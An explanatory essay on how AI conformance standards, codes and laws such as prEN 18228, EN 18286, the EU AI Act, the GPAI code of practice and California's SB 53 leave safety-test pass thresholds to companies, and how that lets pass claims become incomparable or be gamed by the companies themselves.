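# What happens to safety claims when standards leave pass thresholds to implementers

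## From a model's behaviour to a "pass": the choices a standard can fix or leave open

A safety claim for an AI system is often a company's statement that the system, or the way the company manages it, conforms to a published document such as a technical standard, a code of practice or a law. A conformance specification is any document that sets out what an organisation or system must do or show to make this claim. The company that applies the specification to its own system and makes the claim is the implementer, or in European Union texts the provider.

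Many conformance specifications for AI fix the vocabulary, the assessment steps and the report format, but let the implementer choose the pass mark. Two companies can then publish the same claim about systems that behave quite differently. A company also has to make other choices before it can say "pass".

In an invented example, a chain of hardware stores plans to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about products and deliveries. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write plausible replies, and it can answer the same question differently each time. Before launch, the chain wants to state that the chatbot has passed a test for harmful answers, but someone has to make six choices before it can do so.

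### Six choices behind one word

A harm test needs a definition of harm. Instructions for building a weapon surely count. A recommendation to mix bleach with an acidic descaler, which gives off chlorine gas, is harder to classify because the customer had no bad intent and the answer is just wrong. A tester could classify it as an inaccuracy and leave it out of the harm test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats inaccuracy and undesirable content as separate risks with separate tests.

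Then the testers need prompts, the questions they will put to the chatbot. Ordinary customers' questions will draw fewer harmful answers than questions from people trying to break the chatbot. The prompts also have to match the definition of harm, and in published test sets they sometimes don't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, went through ten prompts that an earlier study had filed under forbidden political activity. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly within the rules.

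The result also depends on the number of prompts. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 3 per cent of such prompts still has about a 5 per cent chance of giving none in a test of 100.

Reading every reply carefully takes time, so testers commonly give the replies to a judge, a person or (more often now) a language model that decides whether each reply is unsafe. The judge works from instructions, a rubric and a scale, and this whole procedure for turning a reply into a safety score is called the scorer. Scorers differ in what they count as unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of prompts with a scoring method. One counts any reply that raises an ethical concern, while another counts only replies with specific harmful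 details. Testers also need a policy for replies on which judges disagree. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety tests, includes that policy among the factors behind a judge's score, which "is not a property of the target model alone".

Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly on different systems. Write α for the share of prompts on which a system truly behaves unsafely, TPR for the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The unsafe rate is the share of test prompts on which the scorer finds the behaviour unsafe, and its expected value is

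TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give unsafe replies half the time (α = 0.5), and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured rates of unsafe replies still differ, at 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76 per cent of the first system's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its safe ones. For the second system, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent.

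Because replies vary, the testers also need a counting rule for combining the results of single attempts. Suppose every prompt has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful reply on any one attempt. With one attempt per prompt, the expected unsafe rate is 1 per cent. If the testers try each prompt fifty times and count it as unsafe when any reply is harmful, the same chatbot's expected rate is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or just under 40 per cent.

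There is also no fixed formula for converting one figure into the other. If one prompt in a hundred fails every time and the rest never fail, both rules give 1 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The hardware chain's choice of rule depends on whether it is more concerned about what a typical customer meets, which is closer to one attempt, or what a stubborn prankster can get, which is closer to fifty.

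The next choice is the cutoff, or pass threshold, which is the score or risk level at which a result counts as a pass. It is part of the company's acceptance criteria, the rules it uses to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA holds that no universal baseline can suit every application and that each organisation must set its own. In its guide, IMDA recommends a cutoff of zero failures on the benchmark for illegal content and for topics such as self-harm. In other cases, a company can compare its application with human staff, competing products, the underlying model or the application's previous version.

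The guide's worked case is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which starts from 95 per cent safe responses and lets users adjust the figure. At 95 per cent the hardware chain's chatbot passes comfortably on one attempt per prompt and fails badly on fifty. (A capability threshold, despite the name, is a different thing: a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop.)

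The remaining question is who makes these choices. The chain could make them all itself, run the test and announce the result. It could hire an outside tester, but the tester may still use the chain's definition of harm and its cutoff. Only the running of the test is then independent. Or a regulator could set some of the values for everybody. Even plain benchmark scores rarely come from more than one party. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs.

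### A form with six blanks

A specification can name all six choices and require the implementer to report each one, but leave them all open. Here is such a form for the hardware chain, completed in two ways.

| Choice | What the form requires | One permitted entry | Another permitted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Definition in use | Help with crime or violence | The same, plus insults and dangerous product advice |
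| Prompts | Source and number | 100 typical customer questions | 1,000 questions designed to provoke |
| Scoring | Judge, rubric and scale | Unsafe if the reply has usable harmful detail | Unsafe if the reply raises any ethical concern |
| Counting | Attempts and rule | One attempt | Any failure in fifty attempts |
| Cutoff | Pass threshold | 95% of prompts safe | 99.9% of prompts safe |
| Decision | Who chose, who tested | The chain, for both | A regulator chose, a laboratory tested |

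Both entries satisfy the form. HZN's *Types of standards*, a glossary from the Croatian Standards Institute, calls this sort of document a "standard on data to be provided", which lists characteristics and leaves suppliers or purchasers to state the values.

AI already has several partial versions. SPDX, a format for recording what a piece of software contains, has a field called *metricDecisionThreshold* that holds the threshold behind a reported metric. The field's documentation mentions 0.5 as an example but doesn't prescribe a value. This threshold sorts single outcomes, which is one step before applying a pass mark to the whole test. The draft international edition of the format, from ISO/IEC, has an "AI profile compliance point" in its chapter on conformance, but a company can comply by filling in the record properly.

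Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, built a shared format for test results, with fields for who ran the test, how the model generated its replies and whether a high score is good or bad. They cite two published scores for an older model, LLaMA 65B, on the same named exam. It scored 63.7 in one and 48.8 in the other because the testers used different software. The repository accepts both scores as valid and records the reason for the gap alongside them. That is sensible in an archive, but if a certificate accepted both, the same wording could describe results about fifteen points apart.

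### Processes, test methods and performance

Three kinds of standard matter here, and they differ in what they fix. A process standard sets requirements for how people work, such as requiring a restaurant cook to write down the fridge temperature every morning. A test-method standard sets out how to measure, for example by pushing a probe into the thickest part of the chicken and waiting until the reading settles. A performance standard, which HZN would class under product standards, sets the required result, such as a temperature of 75 °C at the centre of the chicken. Of these requirements, only the last gives a diner much information about the meal, and even that depends on the probe instructions, since a thermometer near the surface reads higher.

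For AI, process and test-method documents are the easier ones to write. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is test-method guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators comparing models use the same criteria, rubrics and graders to judge the outputs. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not cover what score is good enough.

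A standard's wording also determines whether a cutoff is binding. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" in a European standard marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so implementers don't have to meet a cutoff stated with "should".

There are decent reasons for a standard to leave performance thresholds open. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards fix the methods and the form of the evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 testing firms, draws the same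 contrast between a clinical application and a customer-service chatbot.

Standards also leave thresholds open because evaluation methods are immature. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". A committee that sets a threshold too early could commit everyone to a bad test.

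Context explains why a hospital and a hardware chain should have different cutoffs, but not why two hardware chains should. Until somebody writes a profile for their sector, each chain sets its own cutoff. One compromise is to set a minimum requirement for everyone and let each company be stricter. IMDA's cutoff of zero for illegal content would be such a minimum if the guide were binding.

### Three strengths of comparability

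Two claims in the same words are comparable if the evidence for each supports the same conclusion, or if a reader can convert the evidence so that it does. In the strongest case, both claims rest on the same evidence. For example, two hardware chains might both announce a pass after using the same definition of harm, comparable prompts, the same scorer and counting rule, and the same cutoff. A customer can then read the two announcements as equivalent.

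Results that convert to a common scale are the next best thing. A kitchen that reports in Celsius can compare temperatures with one that reports in Fahrenheit because a formula connects the two scales. AI test scores seldom come with such a formula, as the two counting rules show, but a reference system can help. This is a fixed model that testers run alongside others, stating results relative to it.

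MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots against a reference system in its AILuminate benchmark. A "Good" chatbot gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference, and a "Poor" one gives more than three times as many. MLCommons builds the reference from the two best performers among open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gave violating responses to 2 per cent of the prompts, a chatbot at 3.5 per cent would rate "Fair". A harsher scorer would leave the ratio unchanged only if it raised both counts in the same proportion.

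Agreement on rankings is weaker than agreement on scores. Suppose two scorers disagree on every figure but always put chatbot A ahead of chatbot B. That is enough for a buyer choosing between the two, but it doesn't help someone reading pass claims, because A's owner may have used the harsh scorer and failed while B's owner used the mild one and passed. Rankings can also be only partly stable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that they held steady for the safest and least safe models but shifted for those in the middle.

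### Incomparability and gaming

Pass results can be incomparable even when companies act in good faith. One hardware chain has had trouble with pranksters, so it counts any failure in fifty attempts. Another knows that its customers ask one question and leave, so it counts single attempts. Both chose their method carefully and documented it, but "passed" means different things on their websites.

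Gaming means choosing a cutoff because the system can pass it. A more lenient scorer or an easier counting rule has the same effect but is less visible. It is hard to infer intent from a single case. Suppose a chain measures 93 per cent safe responses against a planned cutoff of 95, then decides that 90 is right for its context. This looks like gaming, but the chain may have added a human check on risky questions in the meantime, and IMDA accepts later safeguards of this kind as a justification for lowering a threshold after the test.

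The guide's main protection is to set the threshold before testing, which prevents "moving goalposts". This helps less when a company already knows roughly how its system scores. The guide lets a company with no other point of comparison base its threshold on a quick sample test, which gives the company that knowledge.

Either failure can occur without the other. If every company published all six choices and the individual replies, outsiders could rescore the results and compare them, even if each company had picked a cutoff it was sure to clear. If a regulator set one cutoff for all companies but left the choice of scorer open, companies could no longer pick an easy cutoff, but even honest companies' passes would still mean different things.

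Incomparability and gaming also require different evidence. To show incomparability, someone can score the same model under two sets of permitted choices and get two different verdicts. To detect gaming, one has to check whether companies set cutoffs that their own results barely meet, whether they loosen those cutoffs after a failure, and whether the cutoffs track what the system can achieve more closely than the harm it could do.

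## What AI standards, codes and laws fix and what they leave open

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard, prEN 18228, on how companies should manage the risks of their AI systems. The May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), leaves the pass mark to providers in its scope clause. They have to set objective criteria for whether a risk is acceptable, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international risk standard for that industry, has the same sentence with "manufacturers" in place of "providers".

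The sentence matters because of the draft's intended legal role. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications or AI used as a safety component in a regulated product. A company can meet these requirements in its own way or follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following one earns a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless shown otherwise. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence, because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

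Suppose two companies make AI fall detectors for elderly people who live alone, and both products count as high-risk. One company allows its detector to miss 2 per cent of falls, and the other allows 10 per cent. Both limits are objective in that an outsider with the test data could check them. If prEN 18228 becomes a harmonised standard with its present scope, both companies could meet it by following its process and gain the same presumption of conformity.

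### How prEN 18228 handles risk criteria

DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute's contents list for the draft, gives the structure of clause 4.4, which deals with the criteria. The clause begins with general requirements, followed by a process for establishing and updating criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Another process covers the system's overall residual risk. An earlier clause makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. These headings fit the scope clause, since they concern how a company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

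The word in the heading most relevant to gaming is "updating". A sound updating process would have to separate revisions made for a good reason from those that merely follow a failed test. The simplest way to do this is to require a dated record of each change and of the test results the company had at the time.

Annex D covers the objective evidence behind the criteria, so a reader would hope to learn there what makes 2 per cent a better-founded choice than 10. The annex is about a page long and is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but adds no requirements. A section of Annex C on criteria for interference with fundamental rights is also informative. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, which a company can get by observation, measurement or testing. A company can use such evidence to establish how often a detector misses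 a fall, but needs more than that to decide how many missed falls are acceptable.

The closest thing to an external limit is the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the provider has to take into account. The draft defines it as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most fall detectors on the market missed 2 per cent of falls, a company would have trouble defending one that missed 10 per cent. But this limit depends on what other companies do and whether outsiders know about it. In a new product category, where each company tests in its own way, there may be no accepted figure.

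The pass mark also matters more than the scope clause suggests because, under a note in the definitions, checking a system's conformity with the document includes checking that its overall residual risk is acceptable. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the risk is acceptable as well as whether the company followed the required process, but the company sets the criteria for acceptability. An auditor who thinks 10 per cent is too many missed falls could challenge the reasoning behind the figure or argue that it ignores the state of the art, but could not cite a number in the standard.

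The draft can still change, as a warning on its cover states. ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the Greek standards body took comments on it from 7 May to 30 June 2026, but these may have less effect than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the bodies skip the formal vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, an objection to the scope sentence would have to wait for a second edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the way these standards are developed.

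### Test limits in EN 18286

One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is already in force. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to make sure its products meet the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act and as applicable to every sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October.

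On testing, the consultation draft goes a step further than the scope of prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the text from October 2025, requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The plans also have to suit the product's purpose and its foreseeable misuse, and they have to be reproducible, with the test conditions written out. (The published edition may word this differently.)

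So a company has to write down a pass mark or an equivalent. The maker of one fall detector could plan to test it on 200 staged falls by volunteers on carpet and tiles, with a minimum of 180 detections. A competitor could plan to use 500 recordings of real falls in nursing homes, with a minimum of 490. Both plans set a numerical minimum, and another laboratory could repeat either test. The reproducibility requirement makes each result easier to check, but it doesn't make the two tests more alike.

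The draft also requires a provider to validate its product, meaning check that it suits its purpose, before putting it on the market. The provider has to follow arrangements it has planned and documented, so the limit should be written down before the final test. But a company can still run a pilot first and then write down a limit it already expects to meet, as it can under IMDA's advice to set thresholds before testing.

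The quality documentation is meant for auditors. The provider keeps it available for the authorities and for notified bodies, which are the organisations that EU countries authorise to check products. An authority can demand the documents with a reasoned request. A nursing home that wants to buy fall detectors gets the instructions for use. The draft's list of contents for these instructions includes matters such as installation and maintenance, but not the limits in the test plan. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards themselves, but the full text of EN 18286 doesn't contain any company's cutoff.

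How much a provider has to explain also depends on how it chooses to meet the Act's requirements. The draft allows several routes, including other standards and a company's own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors can rely on a method it developed itself after an in-depth assessment of the risks. A provider that takes this route has to document and justify its measures, with objective evidence that it meets every requirement. One that follows a harmonised standard which fully covers a requirement only has to record that it did so. This lighter duty makes sense if the committee that wrote the standard has already justified the measures, but less sense for a risk level that the committee left providers to set. Much therefore depends on how firmly the final text of prEN 18228 requires providers to justify their criteria.

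### What the AI Act and the Commission's request add

The AI Act itself already leaves the cutoff open. Article 9, on risk management, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no level. VDE, a German engineering association, reads this to mean that the provider makes the judgment and may not market the system if it finds the risk unacceptable. The article does require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

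Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness roughly means that the system keeps working in bad conditions, for example when someone knocks over the lamp next to the fall detector's camera. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, so the nursing home would learn that one detector catches 98 per cent of falls and the other 90. These results are more useful to a buyer than cutoffs, provided that both makers used the same metric on similar falls. But Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider, so one maker could report the share of falls its detector catches and the other the share of alarms that were real.

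*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, treats "appropriate" and "state of the art" as the criteria for determining what controls a provider needs. A court or a market authority could eventually give these terms a firmer meaning by ruling that a particular detector fell short. Until then, a provider has to work out what they mean alone or with its auditor.

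In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission mostly asks the standards bodies to make providers set the thresholds, rather than set them themselves. Under the accuracy standards, providers should "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels, with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in mind. The standards should establish tools and metrics only "where justified", for particular kinds of system, to measure accuracy against suitably defined levels. That clause leaves room for a performance standard, but the committee decides whether one is justified.

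The Commission also writes that harmonised standards are performance-based and so help to create equal conditions of competition. That is true when the standard sets the required level of performance. When each provider sets its own level, the two makers of fall detectors have the same paperwork, but the one with a cutoff of 10 per cent has an easier and probably cheaper engineering job.

The request covers assessments by outside organisations and by the provider itself. For job-application software, for instance, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment. The provider can then choose the metric, set the cutoff, run the test and declare that the product conforms, although an authority may check its file later.

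The standards on accuracy and robustness are still at an early stage. The committee first planned them as one document, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as general requirements plus "a method to contextualize" them for particular users, domains or applications. Makers of fall detectors could have used such a method to get from "appropriate accuracy" to a figure for their product. The committee has since split the work in two, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a project start of 4 August 2026 for both accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5). The two-sentence abstract for the accuracy standard in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. It doesn't mention the method for adapting the requirements, but such a short abstract is thin evidence that the committee has dropped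 it.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The lack of standards was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. In October 2026 EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, so no company can yet claim a presumption of conformity by applying prEN 18228 with a risk level it chose itself.

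### Risk tiers and thresholds for the largest models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a different part of the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). There are no harmonised standards for such models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament research service notes that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

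Under Commitment 4 of the code, a company decides whether a model's systemic risks, meaning those that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale, are acceptable. It has to divide each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, for example, the lowest tier might be a model that explains textbook material, and a higher one a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Companies may use a different kind of criterion for some risks, but not for the four the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

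The company then has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justify why this approach is good enough and leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead. It puts all of this in a written safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

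This is more than the scope clause of prEN 18228 requires. An official can ask why a company set a tier where it did, and the company must already have written down its reasons. Requiring a tier that the model has not reached also ensures that some tier remains to trigger new safeguards. But a company could meet this requirement by setting its top tier far beyond what its models can do. The safety margin only has to be appropriate, so the company also decides its size unless the AI Office objects.

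The code is more concrete about responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires each company to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The document includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. Two companies using it can reach fairly similar answers on who is in charge of a risk, but they could still disagree completely about how much of that risk they may accept.

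California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for their most powerful models and to follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model of this kind.

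Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Of the six choices behind a "pass", the law fixes part of the definition of harm and little else. It doesn't say how capable a model has to be before such an incident becomes a material risk, or which tests would show it. Using the same definition of harm, one developer could set its threshold at a model that helps experts work faster, while another could set it at one that lets beginners do what experts do.

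Developers may change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so readers can compare the old and new thresholds. They can redact some information, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law enforces each company's own framework, a company that misses a strict threshold may be in violation while one that meets a lax threshold complies.

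### The texts side by side

The table compares the texts on the points that matter for comparability and gaming. The entries for prEN 18228 are based on its scope clause and headings, and those for EN 18286 on the October 2025 draft.

| Text | What it fixes | What the company chooses | Written down and justified? | Set in advance? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | A risk process and a duty to have objective criteria | Acceptable risk levels | Criteria are compulsory; the annex on evidence for them is guidance | No timing in the scope clause | No duty in the scope clause |
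| EN 18286 | Management processes and the contents of test plans | Limits or ranges for passing | Written in the test plan; extra justification if the company uses its own method | Yes, in the test plan | No duty in the testing clause; auditors and authorities have access |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk must be acceptable | What is acceptable, and the test thresholds | Part of the documented risk system; thresholds must suit the purpose | Yes | No duty in the article |
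| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy must be appropriate | Metric and level | Metric and level appear in the instructions for use | No timing | Users of the system receive the instructions |
| EU code, Commitment 4 | Measurable tiers, at least one still unreached, plus a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how big the margin is | Both | Yes, in the framework | A summary, where necessary for managing systemic risk |
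| SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe and the topics of the framework | Capability thresholds | Written; justification for material changes | Yes, but the developer can revise them | Yes, with redactions |

None of these texts sets a numerical cutoff for a test result, but they differ in what an outsider can find out. Under SB 53, a reader can look up how a developer approaches its thresholds and complain that they are too high, while under EN 18286 the company and its auditor discuss this between themselves.

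The effect of a duty to set a threshold in advance also depends on who can see the threshold. If it is published with a date, anyone can see a later change. If it is in an internal test plan, the date is only as reliable as the company's filing, and someone with access has to compare the versions. The EN 18286 draft requires version control for documents, which helps auditors who ask to see earlier versions.

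### Do sector profiles supply the missing numbers?

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards contain "hooks" where sector profiles can insert their own numerical targets. In their example, a general standard on robustness defines families of tests, and a profile for AI that helps hospitals with triage refers to them. The profile adds a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the system flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears), for stated ranges of how common the illness is. It also requires that the system's confidence be about equally reliable across demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with quite different thresholds, and laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

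That is a good design because it would let a buyer compare two triage systems that had to meet the same thresholds, without applying hospital thresholds to railways. Makers of fall detectors would similarly get their own thresholds, perhaps a minimum detection rate for falls on hard floors and a limit on false alarms per week. The Commission supports the premise in its request, where it concedes that standards can't always consider each specific purpose. According to the introduction to prEN 18228, other standards or regulations can require specific risk methods for a particular system.

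But the design only works if somebody writes the profiles. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the major documents of the international and European AI committees, both published and in preparation, as of July 2026. Only one of its 46 entries names a sector. That document, guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, is unfinished, and the committee plans it as a technical report, which informs but does not set requirements.

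Several other entries cover specific tasks, such as evaluation methods for computer vision or language processing. These could usefully make test methods more alike, but the same task can be used in sectors with different tolerances for error. Cameras that detect falls and cameras that detect ripe tomatoes both use computer vision, but nobody would give them the same permitted miss rate.

The sheet doesn't rule out profiles elsewhere. It leaves out minor documents, and committees for particular industries do their own work on AI. For example, ISO's committee for road vehicles published a specification on AI safety in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. Some products must also meet older safety laws with their own standards. Still, if general standards left out the numbers because profiles were about to supply them, the committees' lists would probably include more profiles.

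Under the Commission's request, standards "may" include specifications for certain sectors, but nobody is obliged to write them. Bisconti and Galisai warn of gaps in supervision, where a sector's authority and the digital technology authority each assume that the other is responsible for a control. The same can happen with cutoffs if the general AI committee leaves the number to the sector and the sector's experts assume that the committee has set it. The company then sets the number itself.

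Time is also short. The first harmonised standard came more than three years after the Commission's first request in May 2023. At that pace, a profile started today would arrive in 2030, well after the high-risk rules begin to apply. Building on finished general standards could speed this up, but most of the general standards are still drafts.

When nobody knows the right threshold yet, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release with close monitoring. A company could install its fall detector in fifty flats where a carer still looks in every evening, then expand to five hundred if the detector misses few falls. This is a sensible way to learn what cutoff is realistic. The company still needs a cutoff, though, because it has to decide how many missed falls count as "few" before it expands, and another maker might choose a different number.

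As with the two hardware chains, differences between sectors don't justify two makers of fall detectors using different cutoffs, or either maker keeping its cutoff from the buyer. They are also a weak reason to leave the scoring open. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to require both confidence intervals for safety metrics and test environments where outsiders can repeat a measurement. A general standard could also require companies to publish their cutoffs and the reasons for them without waiting for any sector committee, because companies can disclose their cutoffs before anyone has agreed on the right one.

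## Theory: what a pass tells a reader when the claimant sets the cutoff

Suppose that all makers of customer-service chatbots use the same test and the same scorer, and that their unsafe rates are spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent. A buyer who knows only this expects a chatbot picked at random to have an unsafe rate of 10 per cent. If a regulator sets a cutoff of 2 per cent for everyone, one maker in ten passes, and those who pass average 1 per cent. If the cutoff is 10 per cent, half of them pass and average 5 per cent. Under either cutoff, learning that a chatbot passed lowers the unsafe rate the buyer expects.

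If each maker instead chooses its cutoff after seeing its result, the maker with 17 per cent picks 18, and every chatbot passes. Passing chatbots then average 10 per cent, which is what the buyer expected before any testing, so a pass gives the buyer no information.

The loss is smaller if makers choose different cutoffs for reasons unrelated to their results. Suppose half of them use 2 per cent and half use 10, and the two groups are equally safe on average. Then 30 per cent of makers pass, with an average unsafe rate of 4.3 per cent. The buyer still learns something from a pass, but can't tell whether the maker met the strict cutoff or only the loose one.

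In all these cases the buyer sees only the word "passed". If the maker with 17 per cent also has to publish its cutoff of 18, a buyer who suspects that makers fit their cutoffs to their results can work out roughly how unsafe the chatbot is. Much of the economic theory on tests and certificates is about when buyers can make this kind of inference.

### Fixing a lenient test in advance

A maker that sets its threshold before the test, as IMDA and the EN 18286 draft call for, can still choose a test that suits it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much choosing the test can help the one who chooses it. In their model, a sender designs a test, and a receiver sees the design and the result before making a decision. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and has to report the outcome to a judge.

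The same numbers work for chatbots. Of 100 chatbots, 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe, and neither the maker nor the buyer knows which are which. The buyer will buy a chatbot if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. Without a test, the buyer buys none, since each has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe. With a perfect test, the 30 safe chatbots pass and the buyer buys them.

The maker can do better with a worse test. If a share *x* of the unsafe chatbots pass along with all the safe ones, the chance that a passing chatbot is safe is

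0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The probability that a passing chatbot is safe is at least one half as long as *x*, the share of unsafe chatbots that pass, is no greater than 3/7. So the maker's best test passes all 30 safe chatbots and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. In total, 60 per cent pass, and the buyer buys all of them.

The buyer knows how the test works and that the maker designed it to sell chatbots, so they aren't fooled. They buy a chatbot that passes because even odds are just good enough. But they gain nothing from the test. If they had refused every chatbot, they would have been right about 70 in 100. With the test, they rightly buy 30 and rightly refuse 40, so they are still right about 70. With a perfect test, they would have been right about all 100.

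More demanding buyers get a stricter test. If they insist on a 90 per cent chance that a chatbot is safe, the maker can let only about three unsafe ones through, and the pass rate falls from 60 to 33 per cent. In the example with evenly spread unsafe rates, a maker that doesn't yet know its own rate would also choose the loosest ordinary cutoff that still convinces buyers. If they accept an average unsafe rate of up to 4 per cent among chatbots that pass, that cutoff is 8 per cent.

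Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender (here, the seller) can't secretly swap the test or misreport its result. They give clinical trials as a real example, because major medical journals only consider trials that researchers registered before enrolling any patients. These safeguards are about the strongest anyone has proposed for AI tests, but in the model the buyer still gains nothing when the seller picks the test. A demanding buyer helps, as does having someone other than the seller choose the cutoff.

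### Outside certifiers may also reveal little

Having an independent certifier set the cutoff doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because certifiers have commercial interests too. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that can find out a product's quality and decide how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, the certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

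Makers can have a reason to buy a certificate even when it contains no information, as Celik and Strausz (2026) explain in *Informative Certification*. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose buyers would pay €100 for a chatbot with an unsafe rate of 0, nothing for one at 20 per cent, and amounts in proportion in between. The average chatbot is worth €50. A certifier offers a certificate to anyone who pays €50, and buyers assume that a chatbot without one is the worst possible. Every maker except the very worst then buys a certificate, because its chatbot would otherwise sell for nothing. Certified chatbots sell for €50, all of which goes to the certifier, and buyers know no more than before.

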